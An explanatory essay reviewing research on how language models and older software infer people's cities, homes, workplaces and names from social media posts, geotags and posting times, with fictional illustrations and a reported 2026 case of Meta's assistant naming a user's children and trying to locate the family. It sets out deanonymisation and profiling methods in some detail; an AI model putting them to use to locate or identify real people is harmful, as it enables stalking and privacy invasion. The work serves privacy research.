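A conventional tool for spotting personal details in text scored 29.5%. With the simpler method, GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, scored only 4.5 points higher than GPT-4. Dividing the work helped every model, especially those that had scored poorly without it. Llama 3 scored above 80% either way, and anyone can run it on their own hardware, so no company can refuse the request. But SynthPAI has been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on it.

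*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on part of SynthPAI with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and reports that they got 86.7% to 88.7% of all attributes right. The highest score came from Staab and colleagues' simple method, which had scored 76% with GPT-4 two years earlier. Much of that rise may come from the scoring, because Khan and colleagues also accepted a correct but broader place, such as the right country when the label was a city. They also used a filtered set of 700 labels. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports far lower accuracy, around 50%, for openly available models before applying its defence.

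The most exact location in a SynthPAI profile is a city, so in all these tests a model that could name a person's street would score no higher than one that named only the city. Models stronger than GPT-5 have come out since, but a higher score on SynthPAI would not show that they are any better at finding homes.

Khan and colleagues also examined how many posts an answer depends on, which bears on whether small clues add up as geotags do. Their program cites the posts behind each answer. In real Reddit histories, it typically cited about 3% of a person's posts for an answer about age or sex. By comparison, the home cluster held 45% of the average user's tweets in the LPAuditor study. On SynthPAI, the team took correct answers for 30 people, deleted the posts the program had cited and reran the program. It still got 66% of the answers right, compared with 81% when the team deleted the same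 number of posts at random. Location was among the attributes for which accuracy fell most.

Clues in text are therefore much sparser than geotags from home, but people often leave more than one. This partly supports the comparison with geotags. Someone who deletes their only comment about hook turns may have mentioned a local football club elsewhere, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the second clue gives a more exact location than the first.

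### Whether models beat people or only cost less

Staab and colleagues claim that models sometimes infer more than people can, and that models do the same work faster and more cheaply. These two claims need separate evidence.

The test could hardly have shown GPT-4 noticing things that people miss, because people wrote the answers. If GPT-4 had noticed something that a labeller missed and given a different city, the researchers would have marked it wrong. Its score of 85.5% is the rate at which it agreed with the labellers. On the 222 labels that two people had checked and agreed on, the rate rose to 92.7%. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore reflect doubtful labels, although those 222 may also have been easier.

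GPT-4 saw only the text, yet it got many of the 51 labels for which the labellers had needed the name of the forum. This is the best evidence that it did better than people, but the researchers don't report how many of the 51 it got. Their guidelines also let labellers tick the "required subreddit" box when they already strongly suspected the answer and the forum's name only confirmed it, so a person with only the text might have guessed some of the 51 correctly too.

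SynthPAI could have settled whether models can infer more than human readers, because its correct answers come from fictional profiles rather than from readers' guesses. A human labeller's answers matched the profiles 83% of the time, which left room for a model to do better. But Yukhymenko and colleagues then kept only the labels that the human had got right, so the human score on those labels is 100% by design and no model can beat it. Du and colleagues had a similar problem with real Reddit users. They checked 1,000 of AutoProfiler's inferences by hand and counted one as correct only if two of the researchers agreed with it.

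None of these studies compared a model with professional investigators, either. Staab and colleagues, who are computer scientists, did their own labelling. Language models have beaten older software at guessing the sex of Twitter users. In a 2018 competition, the best program trained for the task reached 82.2%. GPT-4, without special training, reached 90.2% on a sample of the same size from the competition's training data. But that result doesn't involve location or a comparison with people, and it remains unproven that models can infer more than skilled people.

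The evidence on time and money is much stronger. Two people needed a combined 112 hours to label the 520 profiles, or about 13 minutes per profile. GPT-4 processed them all in 27.5 minutes. At $20 an hour, the human work would have cost about $2,250, compared with about $20 for the model. Staab and colleagues conclude from these figures that the model needed about a hundredth of the money and 1/240 of the time.

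The comparison somewhat overstates the model's speed advantage, because the labellers also had to rate the certainty and difficulty of every answer, and the researchers ran eight requests to GPT-4 at once. Run one at a time, the requests would have taken up to 3.7 hours, which is still about 30 times faster than the labellers. Du and colleagues report a similar gap for Twitter users, with AutoProfiler taking 30 seconds and $0.59 per person and a human profiler taking roughly an hour. That makes the system 120 times faster and, by their estimate, 50 times cheaper. The human figure is rough, but only a very large error in it would change the conclusion.

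Software that works with coordinates, such as LPAuditor, was already fast. Language models can read text almost as fast, including text by people who have never shared their coordinates. At 2023 prices, using them to guess the cities of 10,000 such people would have cost about $400, compared with about $43,000 for human readers. Many of the guesses would have been correct, but they would not have included home addresses.

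## The case that the comparison fails without coordinates

LPAuditor could find a person's address because every tweet it used came with a measurement of the phone's location. A model that reads posts usually has no such measurements, and some argue that it can't make up for them by interpreting the text well. If they are right, the city-level scores in the Reddit test are close to the best that text allows, and stronger models will not locate homes much more precisely.

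### The geotag method without geotags

Methods that find homes from geotags record positions, group the ones that belong together, label each group by time and check the result. The table shows what each step gets from Dessa Orlin's coordinates and what it could get from her words.

| Step | What coordinates supply | What text supplies | What the text lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a position | A latitude and longitude accurate to metres | A place name now and then, or a hint such as a ferry's horn | A position for most posts |
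| Group repeats | The distance between any two posts, so that 90 posts from home form one cluster | Scattered remarks that may or may not concern one place | A way to tell that two remarks come from the same building |
| Label by time | The hours when she posts from each cluster | The kind of place, sometimes outright ("my boss"), and the hour of each post | A point on the map to attach the label to |
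| Check | Dozens of readings of one spot, and an address lookup | Other clues that fit the same city | A second reading of the same spot |

Text is at the greatest disadvantage at the grouping step, where repeated coordinates can be averaged. A single phone reading may be 20 metres off, enough to point to the wrong house, but Dessa posted from home 90 times. If the errors are random and independent, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so 90 readings would bring 20 metres down to about two. The actual gain is smaller because real errors are partly shared, as when a tall building deflects the signal the same way every evening.

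In the study by Drakonakis and colleagues, the farthest tweet in a home cluster was on average about 60 metres from the centre, yet their program, LPAuditor, usually found the right address. For each user's ten largest clusters, LPAuditor also looked up the centre point with a second, more accurate map service, and used that service's address if the two disagreed.

Remarks in posts can't be averaged the way coordinates can. Dessa mentions the night ferry, the full trams and the bakery, but a reader can't tell how far any of them is from her home. Ten mentions of the ferry's horn locate her no more precisely than one. Her posts would reveal as much as her coordinates only if they named the same spot again and again. Hardly anyone does that with their own street, since their friends already know it.

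Even an explicit place name is a poor measure of location. In *Geo-Semantic-Parsing*, first published in 2020, Nizzoli, Avvenuti and colleagues (2025) report that a search for "Rome" in GeoNames, a public database of place names, returned 5,331 records across six continents. Their software used the surrounding text to choose among such records. On almost 10,000 tweets about events, it scored 0.66 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, while the older tools they tested scored at most 0.55. They counted a place as correct if it was within 50 kilometres of the true one; the usual limit in the field is 100 miles. Today's language models are probably much better at choosing the right Rome, but that identifies only a city, not a home or workplace.

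Text has an advantage over coordinates only at the labelling step. Even then, a post about Dessa's boss can identify a cluster as her workplace only if coordinates have already located that cluster.

### Posts about a place and posts from a place

A place name in a post's text or label may be unrelated to where the person was when posting. Drakonakis and colleagues argue that this makes it much harder to put users at a labelled place without coordinates. The labels in their data ranged from places as large as Central Park to a single Starbucks, but they left the study of what labels reveal to future work. LPAuditor's scores therefore apply only to coordinates.

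Suppose Dessa labels a post "Port Ellery Stadium" and writes "What a save!" She could be in the stands or watching at home. If she had written "Freezing up here in the north stand", any reader could tell that she was there. Such wording often resolves the ambiguity, and a language model can use it, unlike older software that only matched place names. But many posts contain no such wording.

Knowing where someone posted from isn't enough to know where they live. Suppose Dessa, who lives in Port Ellery, is on holiday in Sorrel Bay and posts that she misses the bread in Brackwater, where she went to college. Neither the town she mentions nor the town she posted from is her home.

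Most people post more from home than from anywhere else, so when posts have coordinates, a simple rule is to take the largest cluster as home. This found the right address for about 70% of LPAuditor's test users. In *Home Location Identification of Twitter Users*, Mahmud, Nichols and Drews (2014) tried the nearest equivalent for text, guessing that people live in the city they mention most often. This was right for 50% of their test users, all from the 100 largest US cities, even though it only had to find a city rather than an address.

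### What coordinates add to the words

LPAuditor's search for visits to sensitive places gives a rough idea of how much people leave out of their posts' text. The program used coordinates alone to find 6,483 clusters within 25 metres of such a venue, belonging to 1,454 of the 2,047 test users (71%). It also compared each cluster's three most distinctive words with lists of medical, religious and sexual terms, and this supported a visit by 400 of those 1,454 users (27.5%).

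Drakonakis and colleagues report a recall of 94% for the word check, but they calculated it only from clusters whose tweets contained at least one word on the lists, so a visit that the user never wrote about could not lower the score.

A smaller set of 105 sensitive places is more informative. Users had announced their visits to these places through Foursquare, an app for "checking in" at venues, but the word check picked out only 20 of them. It missed some because the word lists were incomplete. A check-in tweet normally names the venue, and a language model would recognise many names that the lists lacked.

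The program also ran a check that ignored the text of the tweets. It looked for places near sensitive venues where a user had posted over several hours or on different days, and found at least one for 896 of the test users, more than twice as many as the word check had. Sex and nightlife venues accounted for about 9% of these places, but only 3% of the visits that the researchers confirmed by reading the tweets. The researchers explain this difference by people's reluctance to mention such venues. That is plausible, but nobody checked where these users had been, and some were probably somewhere else nearby.

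Coordinates can also add detail about a visit that the user does mention. They can show whether a religious service took place in a mosque or a synagogue, and sometimes identify the denomination.

A model with only the text would be at a disadvantage compared with LPAuditor's word check, which compared the words with a list of venues within 25 metres of the coordinates. With that list, a vague remark about test results was enough to suggest a particular clinic. Without the coordinates, the same remark could come from any clinic in the country.

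### Locating people from text before language models

In 2010, Cheng, Caverlee and Lee's *You Are Where You Tweet* estimated Twitter users' cities from the text of their tweets alone, using local words such as "red sox" for Boston. Mahmud and colleagues report that the method placed about 51% of users within 100 miles of their true city but named the exact city for fewer than 5%. A circle with that radius is about the size of Austria.

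Mahmud and colleagues did better, partly because their test was easier. They collected up to 200 recent tweets from each of 9,551 people and had a program choose which of 100 cities each person lived in. The program combined several methods, some of which learned from words or hashtags and others from place names. It first estimated the person's time zone, then chose among the cities there. It was right for 64% of people.

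About 7% of the tweets came from Foursquare and linked to exact venues, so the program had more than words to work with. When the researchers removed the place names and the Foursquare links, accuracy fell to between 34% and 40%. That is far better than a random choice among 100 cities, but the program would still fail to find the right city for most people who never named a place.

Kinsella, Murdock and O'Hare (2011) used the words in people's tweets to identify the right country for 76% of users, the right state for 45%, the right city for 32% and the right zip code for 15%, according to Mahmud and colleagues. The zip-code result is one of the few measurements of how well text alone can place people in a neighbourhood. Because the method is 15 years old, the drop in accuracy from country to zip code is more informative than the scores themselves.

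In *No Place to Hide*, Rusert, Khalid and colleagues (2019) asked whether people can hide their location by avoiding place names. They discarded every test tweet that contained a name from an official US list, which covers parks, schools and churches as well as cities. Their program, Jasoos, then used only the nouns and hashtags in each remaining tweet to rank the cities within a state by how likely the tweet was to have come from each. They tested it in Colorado, Iowa, Oregon and Wisconsin.

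Jasoos learned from other people's geotagged tweets which words belonged to which cities. "Badgers", the name of a college team, pointed to Madison, Wisconsin, all year. The hashtag "#isf2017" pointed to Des Moines only in August, during the Iowa State Fair. The program relied on the most revealing word in each tweet, because combining all the words let several vague ones outweigh a good one. It also ran two models, one trained on the whole period and one trained on a single day, and made no prediction when they disagreed.

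The program gave an answer for 75% of the tweets in Colorado, 62% in Oregon, 50% in Wisconsin and 42% in Iowa. A strict version named the right city for about 446,000 tweets across the four states. The median error was three places in the ranking of cities for Colorado and Oregon, eight for Iowa and 16 for Wisconsin, where the program had 548 cities to choose from.

Rusert and colleagues showed that avoiding place names is not enough to hide one's city. But their program started with the right state, and it located tweets rather than homes. A fan who tweets about the Badgers from the stadium may live two hours away. The program also depended indirectly on coordinates, since it could link a word to a city only because other people had geotagged tweets that contained it.

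### Text alone since language models

A language model has already learned much of this local knowledge from its training data, so it doesn't need new geotagged tweets. But place names still matter a great deal. GPT-4 scored lower in the Reddit test when Staab and colleagues masked them.

*The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* reports a similar drop for a 2026 model built to locate Reddit users. The model was trained to choose among the 50 US states and the District of Columbia using the words people wrote, the forums they posted in and the times of their posts. It picked the right state for 75.4% of 6,413 people left out of its training data. Removing the names of cities, states and countries from the text lowered that to 47.6%.

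Without place names, the model often confused neighbouring states, and the median error, measured between the centres of the states, rose from zero to 211 kilometres. The right state was still among the model's top five choices for 75% of people. The model distinguished US users from everyone else almost as well as before, with an F1 score of 0.90 instead of 0.91.

These figures probably overstate how well the model works, because everyone in the test had stated their location somewhere in their posts. The researchers removed the location names, but people who never give one may be more careful in other ways too. In the full collection of 30 million users, the model assigned a state to only about 5%. Some of the others live outside the United States, but the researchers had also set the model not to name a state when the evidence was weak.

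In all three tests, the methods kept a little under two-thirds of their accuracy without place names. Mahmud and colleagues' best score fell from 64% to 40%, the Reddit model's from 75% to 48% and GPT-4's from 86% to 55%. The tests differ too much for this similarity to be more than a coincidence. Still, all three show that slang, sports teams and local habits reveal a lot about someone's city or state. None of them measured location more precisely than that.

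A language model can also give its answer as coordinates. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Geolocate Linguistic Variations in Social Media Posts*, Savarro, Zago and Zoia (2024) trained three Italian models further on about 13,700 tweets containing dialect or regional Italian, so that they would answer with a region, a latitude and a longitude. The researchers' sample coordinates have four decimal places, which corresponds to about ten metres. The models tended to find the general area, but their answers were wrong by 103 to 125 kilometres on average. The best entry in a 2023 competition on the same data had an average error of 98 kilometres.

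These models were small and saw one tweet at a time. A large current model with years of someone's posts would very likely come closer, but giving coordinates to many decimal places wouldn't make its answer precise. Krumm's simplest rules for car journeys had a median error of about 60 metres because they used measured coordinates. Savarro and colleagues estimated coordinates from the way people write, which varies little within a province.

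### What posting times reveal

Post times can hint at where people live even when the text doesn't, because most people sleep at night. In *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years*, Della Negra, Cinelli and Samory (2026) estimated the time zones of Reddit communities using only the number of comments in each hour. They tested their methods on 1,134 communities about particular places. The best method compared a community's daily pattern with those of communities whose time zones were known. It got the exact hour right for 74% of communities, with an average error of about half an hour.

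A simpler rule, that a community is quietest at 4 a.m. local time, was off by an average of 1.03 hours. A few thousand comments, or less than a month of activity, were enough for results close to the best.

Some of the largest errors came from forums about Pyongyang and the Vatican. Hardly anyone who posts in them lives there, so posting times follow the waking hours of people elsewhere. Place labels have a similar problem, because a post labeled with a place is not always sent from there.

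Della Negra and colleagues make no claims about individuals, who post less than a whole community and keep less regular hours. Mahmud and colleagues tested individuals, and their program chose the correct time zone from four in the US for 76% of people using only the times of their tweets. It was correct for 73% using only the content of the tweets and 78% using both.

A time zone gives only a very rough location. UTC+1 alone covers Denmark, Italy, Algeria and Cameroon, as Della Negra and colleagues point out. Time zones are mainly useful for ruling places out. If Dessa's words fit two ports on opposite sides of an ocean, the hours when she never posts could decide between them. Mahmud and colleagues similarly found that their program's accuracy for cities rose from 58% to 64% when it estimated the time zone before choosing a city.

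Posting times also reveal part of a person's routine. Dessa's posts might thin out between eight and five on weekdays and stop around midnight, which would suggest a day job and a normal night's sleep. LPAuditor used this kind of pattern to decide which of her clusters was home. Without clusters, the pattern can suggest when she is at work, but it can't be used to find the clinic.

### The location data that readers can still see

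The argument so far has assumed that a model gets only words and, at most, times, but in practice it may also get location information. X still shows any place label on a post, and some platforms, such as the Chinese service Weibo, display a region derived from the user's IP address. Anyone who copies a page of posts into a model may include these details without noticing.

A region inferred from an internet address is too broad to lead to a home, but a place label can name a single café. Labels also repeat exactly, which ordinary remarks seldom do. If Dessa labelled 44 posts with the name of her café, a model could count them just as LPAuditor counted her coordinates, and the label would identify the café. Labels expose homes less, because people choose them from a list of named places that rarely includes private houses.

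Such labels are also scarce. One of Mahmud and colleagues' methods picked the city where a user had checked in most often on Foursquare. It was right for only 13% of users, mainly because so few tweets came from check-ins.

Coordinates can also come from other people, so someone who never shares a location can still be easy to find through friends who do. Mahmud and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Sadilek, Kautz and Bigham that estimated where people were at a given time from their friends' geotags. When a person had at least two friends who geotagged at least 100 posts a month, the method found the right neighbourhood or venue 47% of the time, without using any location data from the person. With nine such friends, it was right 57% of the time. Few people have friends who geotag that much, and the places it found were not necessarily people's homes.

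When language models do receive records of places and times, they can use them. Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2024), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Next Location Predictors*, gave models lists of places that people had visited in New York, Tokyo and the Italian city of Ferrara. Each entry gave the time of the visit and a code for the place. The models had five guesses at where the person would go next. GPT-4o, the best of them, included the right place up to 36.2% of the time. Programs designed for the task did so less than 5% of the time in a city whose data they had not been trained on.

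The models relied on people's habits and did badly without a record of repeated visits. In New York, every place they predicted correctly was one the person had already visited, and their explanations often mentioned the hour or the day of the week. The standard test supplied 15 older visits and six recent ones. When Beneduce and colleagues withheld the older visits, accuracy fell by an average of 58%. When they doubled the number of older visits, it rose by about 15%.

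Geotag methods, too, find a home by picking out a place someone keeps returning to at the same hours. Beneduce and colleagues instead asked their models to guess someone's next stop, and the models' 36% is far below LPAuditor's 92%. But guessing the next stop is harder, since people go to many places and mostly sleep in one. A model that can run code could also leave the arithmetic to an ordinary program, because LPAuditor's rules mostly count posts, days and hours.

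The argument from missing coordinates is therefore strong for a model that has only Dessa's words, but much weaker for one that also has her location data. The outcome may depend more on how someone collects her posts than on which model they use. Someone who copies the text from her page will get only what she wrote, such as her jokes about the trams. If she ever shared her home's coordinates, someone who downloads the same posts through X's API and requests the location fields may get those too.

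## The case that identifying the person comes first

The third view is that a model can use posts to work out who someone is and then look up where that person lives or works. The first two views assume that the home or workplace has to be found in the posts themselves. If the third view is right, it matters little that Dessa Orlin never shared her coordinates, because her address doesn't have to be in her posts.

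Geotag researchers mostly worked in the opposite direction. They started with locations and asked whether a location could reveal a name.

### From a location to a name

A home address can reveal a name because few people live there. A rough home area combined with a rough work area can also reveal a name, because neighbours travel to many different workplaces. In *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, Golle and Partridge calculated how many US workers share the same pair of areas.

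| Size of the two areas | Median number of workers with the same pair |
|---|---|
| Census block | 1 |
| Census tract | 21 |
| County | 34,980 |

These numbers include the worker, so the typical worker is the only person with their pair of blocks. Tracts are much larger, averaging 1,500 people, according to *Your Morning Commute is Unique* (2009), a commentary on the paper. Even so, 5% of people are the only ones with their pair of tracts. Golle and Partridge add that people who live and work in different regions are even easier to identify.

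Suppose 40 of the 6,000 residents of Tanner's Quay work in the district around Dessa's clinic. Knowing the neighbourhoods where she lives and works would cut the list of candidates from 6,000 to 40, and knowing her job as well would probably cut it to one.

Other places can also single a person out. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye and colleagues, 2013), which Lermen and colleagues cite, showed that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to distinguish 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. Nobody else in the records matched all four of such a person's points, though the points did not reveal a name. Someone who knew where Dessa had been on four occasions could probably pick out her phone's record and see where the phone was at night. But doing so would require the phone company's data, which is much harder to get than public posts.

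Drakonakis and colleagues checked whether LPAuditor had found the homes of people who seemed to be using pseudonyms. They started with their 2,047 test users and excluded everyone who gave a surname, first with a US Census list of common surnames and then by hand. LPAuditor had found the right home for 171 of the remaining 183 users (93%), about the same rate as for all the test users. It had also found 23 workplaces, but they don't report how many of the 183 had a known workplace, so the success rate is unclear.

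The paper calls identification "a trivial task" at this level of accuracy. That is plausible for a house with one or two residents, but the researchers did not test it by trying to name these users. To protect the users, the team inspected names separately from the location data. Krumm did try to identify drivers from the locations of their car journeys, and could name only about 5% of them.

### From posts to a name

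Posts give different clues than coordinates do. Dessa's posts might reveal her city, her job, her old college and the charity race she runs every spring. Each of these applies to many people, but very few share all four. Websites also publish facts like these next to people's names. A clinic's staff page or a list of race results can confirm a guess about who she is, whereas hardly any page lists a name beside a latitude and longitude.

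Lermen and colleagues tested an agent that used clues like these to correctly name two-thirds of the Hacker News users in their study. The agent searched the web using a model's summary of each person's posts, and cost $1 to $4 per person. The researchers estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours.

The team removed direct identifiers but left in details that would not lead straight to the person in a web search, including employers, universities, cities and the names of colleagues. The agent therefore had many details it could use when people wrote about their careers. The team also ran the agent on three smaller groups.

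| Group | People tested | Named correctly | Named wrongly | No name given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users with LinkedIn pages | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| Reddit users discussing software careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 |
| Scientists in interview transcripts | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 |

The agent named only a quarter of the people discussing software careers, probably because many of them wrote about the field without mentioning an employer or a project. The scientists had given interviews that Anthropic published with some details removed. They are the only group in the table whose names were not already attached to the material, so the researchers had to judge whether each match was right. The scientists had also talked about their past research, which the agent could look for in published papers.

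When LPAuditor uses geotags and mistakes Dessa's café for her workplace, it still returns a place she often visits. But if an agent misidentifies Dessa, any address it then looks up belongs to a stranger. In the Hacker News test, one in ten of the names the agent gave was wrong.

In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Someone who knew Dessa's name and wanted to find her pseudonymous posts would do the same kind of search. For each profile, the method first picked the 100 accounts whose summaries were closest to it in meaning. One model then chose the most likely match or abstained, and a stronger model rated how convincing the match was.

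With the threshold set for 99% precision, the method found 45.1% of the people. An older method, which compared attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages, found 0.1%. The newer method's first step alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from having models compare the candidates. The paper's analysis of pool size gives 33% recall for what appears to be the same test, which is still far above the older method's 0.1%.

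The method did better when there were fewer candidates. At 90% precision, it found 55% of people among 89,000 accounts, 68% among 1,000 and 82% among 100. A model that had worked out Dessa's city and job would therefore have a much easier search, because it would only have to consider Port Ellery's 200 dental hygienists. But people with the same job in the same city would be harder to tell apart than 200 assorted Hacker News users.

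*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a rough location can help reveal a name. A student posts a conference's acceptance email with the personal details hidden and mentions that it is their first paper. Another post praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the student's city. If that city has only one university, an agent can search the conference's public list of accepted papers for that university and find the student's name.

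### From a name to an address

Many people use their real names online, so they don't need to be identified from their posts. Drakonakis and colleagues cite a study that found 5.9% of Twitter accounts to be anonymous and another 20% to lack a full name. Roughly three-quarters of accounts therefore have a full name, and a search for the owner's address could start with that name.

Chen and colleagues built an agent that starts with a person's name and main affiliation, such as a university. It searches the web, discards results that seem to be about someone else, and reads the remaining pages and pictures. It uses what it learns to plan the next search, and repeats the process for up to five rounds in total.

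The team tested the agent on 30 consenting computer scientists. Running on GPT-4o, it collected about 70 facts per person in five minutes. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it collected 96 in 21 minutes, for less than $3. Human checkers judged 92% to 93% of these facts correct. Three doctoral students who did the same task by hand found an average of 15 facts per person in 18 minutes and made no errors.

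The agent looked these facts up rather than recalling them from training. When the researchers asked five models for the same facts without web access, none got more than 7% right.

The paper doesn't report how often the agent found a home address. It groups the facts into 17 categories, one of which combines current location, home address and past addresses. On average, 86.8% of the facts in that category were correct, but a correct city counts as much as a correct street. The figure covers only facts the agent found, so it could be high even if the agent found no location for most people. Another category combines current and past employers with schools, and 89.9% of its facts were correct.

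Chen and colleagues then ran the agent on 30 volunteers from more varied occupations, who checked their own results and confirmed 92% of the facts. In one case, the agent did find a home. It followed a link from the person's homepage to a social media account with geotagged posts from cafés near their workplace in one city and weekend posts from another. From these, it worked out the weekly journey between the cities and the location of the family home, and the person confirmed both.

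The paper doesn't say how precise that location was, or whether the geotags were coordinates or place labels. The case only partly supports the third view, because the agent used the person's name to find the account and then used the geotags to find the home.

A username may be enough for a model to find someone's posts. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, gave models with web access only X usernames and asked for each person's age, gender, socioeconomic status and political leaning. They used the accounts of 1,384 survey respondents. They also created 48 accounts for invented people, 27 of which remained after suspensions.

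OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 identified each attribute of the survey participants correctly more than half the time, except that o3 fell short on politics. Random guessing would be right half the time for gender, which had two options, but only a quarter to a third of the time for the others, which had three or four.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model read the posts. The models also gave answers for suspended accounts, where only a name and a profile picture were visible. They did about as well on gender and politics for these accounts as for active ones.

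None of these studies measured how often a model found the right home or work address. Lermen and colleagues scored names, Chen and colleagues scored broad categories of facts, and Alizadeh and colleagues did not test location at all. There is good evidence that models can work out a person's name from posts, at least for some groups of people, but very little on how often they can then use the name to find an address.

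### A complaint about Meta AI

In September 2026, a mother in the United States complained that Meta's AI assistant had gathered information about her family, including their location. Dupré (2026) reports in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* that she had posted a video of herself singing in the car with one of her young daughters. The assistant suggested asking who the child was. When the mother clicked on the suggestion, the assistant named both daughters, and further suggestions led to their ages.

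The mother told Dupré that none of her existing posts on the account gave the children's names. Most of the information seems to have come from relatives' posts over several years, including a grandmother's photo of one of the girls as a newborn. If so, the assistant could not have found all this information from the mother's posts alone.

The reports give much less detail about the location. In Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026), the mother said the assistant had displayed a message that it was "pinpointing" her location. Marketplace's summary says her location came up. *Μητέρα σοκαρίστηκε όταν AI άρχισε να ρωτά για τις μικρές κόρες της*, a Greek news report by Κυριακίδου (2026), says only that the assistant tried to find where the family lives. Neither report explains whether the assistant found an address or just a town, or whether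 the answer was right.

Marketplace reports that Meta said it had "missed the mark" and had fixed the issue that prompted the questions. That reply does not settle whether the assistant found the family's home.

The complaint rests on the mother's account and her screenshots. She was presumably logged in to her own account, so a stranger might not have received the same answers. It is also unclear whether the location came from the text of posts, place labels or data that Meta holds about its users. Chen and colleagues quote an X user who complained that Grok, X's chatbot, had inferred the user's town from an IP address. Someone who only reads a person's public posts would not have the IP address.

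### Why workplaces could become easier to find than homes

Geotags reveal homes more easily than workplaces, mainly because people post more from home. Starting from a name could make workplaces easier to find than homes, because employers often publish their addresses and the names of their staff. An agent that knew Dessa's name might find her on the clinic's website, which lists the address for patients, even if she rarely posted from work.

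Her home would probably be harder to find, since no one has a reason to advertise it. If she rents, her name may not appear in public property ownership records. If four other people in Port Ellery share her name, a search may return several addresses with nothing to show which is hers.

This reversal is a prediction, and the evidence for it is indirect. The 338 Hacker News users in Lermen and colleagues' test all had LinkedIn pages, which usually name an employer. If every correct identification had also led to the right workplace, the agent would have found 67% of their workplaces, compared with LPAuditor's 55% to 58%. That is an upper limit for this route, and it comes from a test on people who had chosen to publish their careers.

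Chen and colleagues' results offer little support for this view. Facts about employers and schools were correct only three percentage points more often than facts about locations. In the main test, the researchers also gave the agent each person's main affiliation at the start, which was often the person's current workplace.

The name of an employer doesn't always reveal where someone works. If Dessa worked for a chain with 40 clinics, its name would leave 40 possible addresses. Someone who works remotely may rarely visit the employer's office, and an online profile may list a job the person left two years ago. Many cleaners, drivers and warehouse workers have no public staff page. Coordinates avoid some of these problems because they show where a person has been.

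For some self-employed people, searching for a workplace may be the same as searching for a home. If Dessa ran a small business from her house and listed that address for customers, anyone who looked up her workplace would find her home.

To test the prediction, researchers would need volunteers who supplied their real home and work addresses. An agent would start from the volunteers' posts, with names removed, and try to find both addresses. The researchers would have to score homes and workplaces separately and record how often the agent returned a stranger's address.

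Even if workplaces turn out to be easier to find than homes, finding a workplace could still expose a home. Someone who learned where Dessa works could wait outside the clinic at the end of her shift and follow her home to Cordwain Street.

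## Whether clues from many posts add up to an address

If an agent can't work out Dessa Orlin's name, it has to find her home from the posts alone. Sceptics of the comparison with geotags expect the clues to identify only her city or neighbourhood. Simple arithmetic shows what it would take for the clues to identify her address.

### How clues narrow a search

Suppose Ivo Kestrin lives in Halvern, a city of one million people on 100 square kilometres. His posts contain three clues about his home. He hears the freight yard at night, which is true of 1 resident in 10. His street is too steep to cycle up (1 in 5), and his building is red brick (1 in 4). If the clues are independent, people near the yard are no likelier than anyone else to live on a steep street or in red brick, and the fractions multiply:

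1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 5,000 people

Three unremarkable posts have ruled out 99.5% of the city. One phone location reading accurate to 50 metres rules out far more, because a circle of that radius covers about 0.008 square kilometres and has only about 80 residents. But a single reading doesn't show whether Ivo lives there or was visiting a friend, whereas all three clues are about his home.

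In principle, text could narrow the search as far as geotags do. Three more independent clues, each true of 1 resident in 4, would reduce the 5,000 residents to about 78, and six would leave one or two.

In practice, clues overlap. Suppose Ivo's second clue were that he lives near the railway, which is also true of 1 resident in 5. Everyone who hears the freight yard lives near the railway, so this clue rules out nobody else, and 25,000 people remain instead of 5,000. If only half of those who hear the yard lived near the railway, 12,500 would remain. Overlap tends to increase as posts accumulate, because people return to the same few subjects. For example, complaints about the yard, the level crossing and the night trains all give much the same clue.

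Clues can also be wrong. Ivo may exaggerate, or he may have moved since he wrote about the hill. If each clue has a 90% chance of being true, all three are true 73% of the time, but all nine only 39% of the time. A single false clue can rule out his real home. Errors matter less with coordinates, because a few bad readings among 90 barely move the centre of a cluster.

A short list of people does not always mean a small area, either. Clues about Ivo's surroundings may narrow the list to 5,000 people, who could live in one half-square-kilometre district or in patches all over Halvern. Clues about his job or age leave people scattered across the city, so these clues help someone find his name but not his street.

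### A test built from scattered clues

In June 2026, Peng, Huang and colleagues published *What Your Posts Reveal*, which introduces SopriBench, a test of how well models combine clues from different posts. The team first studied 318 real accounts on Instagram and Rednote, a Chinese photo-sharing service, and noted how private facts slip out. They then had a language model invent 50 people, each with 28 private facts ranging from favourite foods to a home address.

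The model planned which facts each person would leak and split many of them into fragments for different posts. It wrote ten posts per person, 500 in all, and an image generator produced pictures to go with them. After seven people corrected the pictures, 1,569 remained. Because the users are invented, the posts can't be used to measure how often real people leak such clues.

Of the 781 facts the posts leak, 8.0% appear more or less outright, 28.6% follow from a single post, and 63.4% are spread over several posts. By the paper's difficulty labels, a smaller share, 50.7%, requires clues from two or more posts. Only 1.4% of the facts, or about 11, can be worked out from the words of a single post.

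Most earlier tests counted an answer as right or wrong. Peng and colleagues wanted a score that gave more credit for a housing estate than for a city, and more for a secret than for a hobby. Each leaked fact has a sensitivity weight from 1 to 5. A language model marks each answer from 0 to 1 for how specific it is, with 0 for a wrong answer. The exposure score is the average of these marks, weighted by sensitivity.

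Suppose Ivo's posts leak his favourite food, which has a weight of 1, and his home address, which has a weight of 4. Suppose also that naming the right city earns half a mark.

| Method | Favourite food | Home address | Simple accuracy | Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses broadly | Right | Right city only | 2 of 2 | (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 5 = 0.6 |
| Answers only when sure | No answer | Exact address | 1 of 2 | (0 × 1 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 0.8 |

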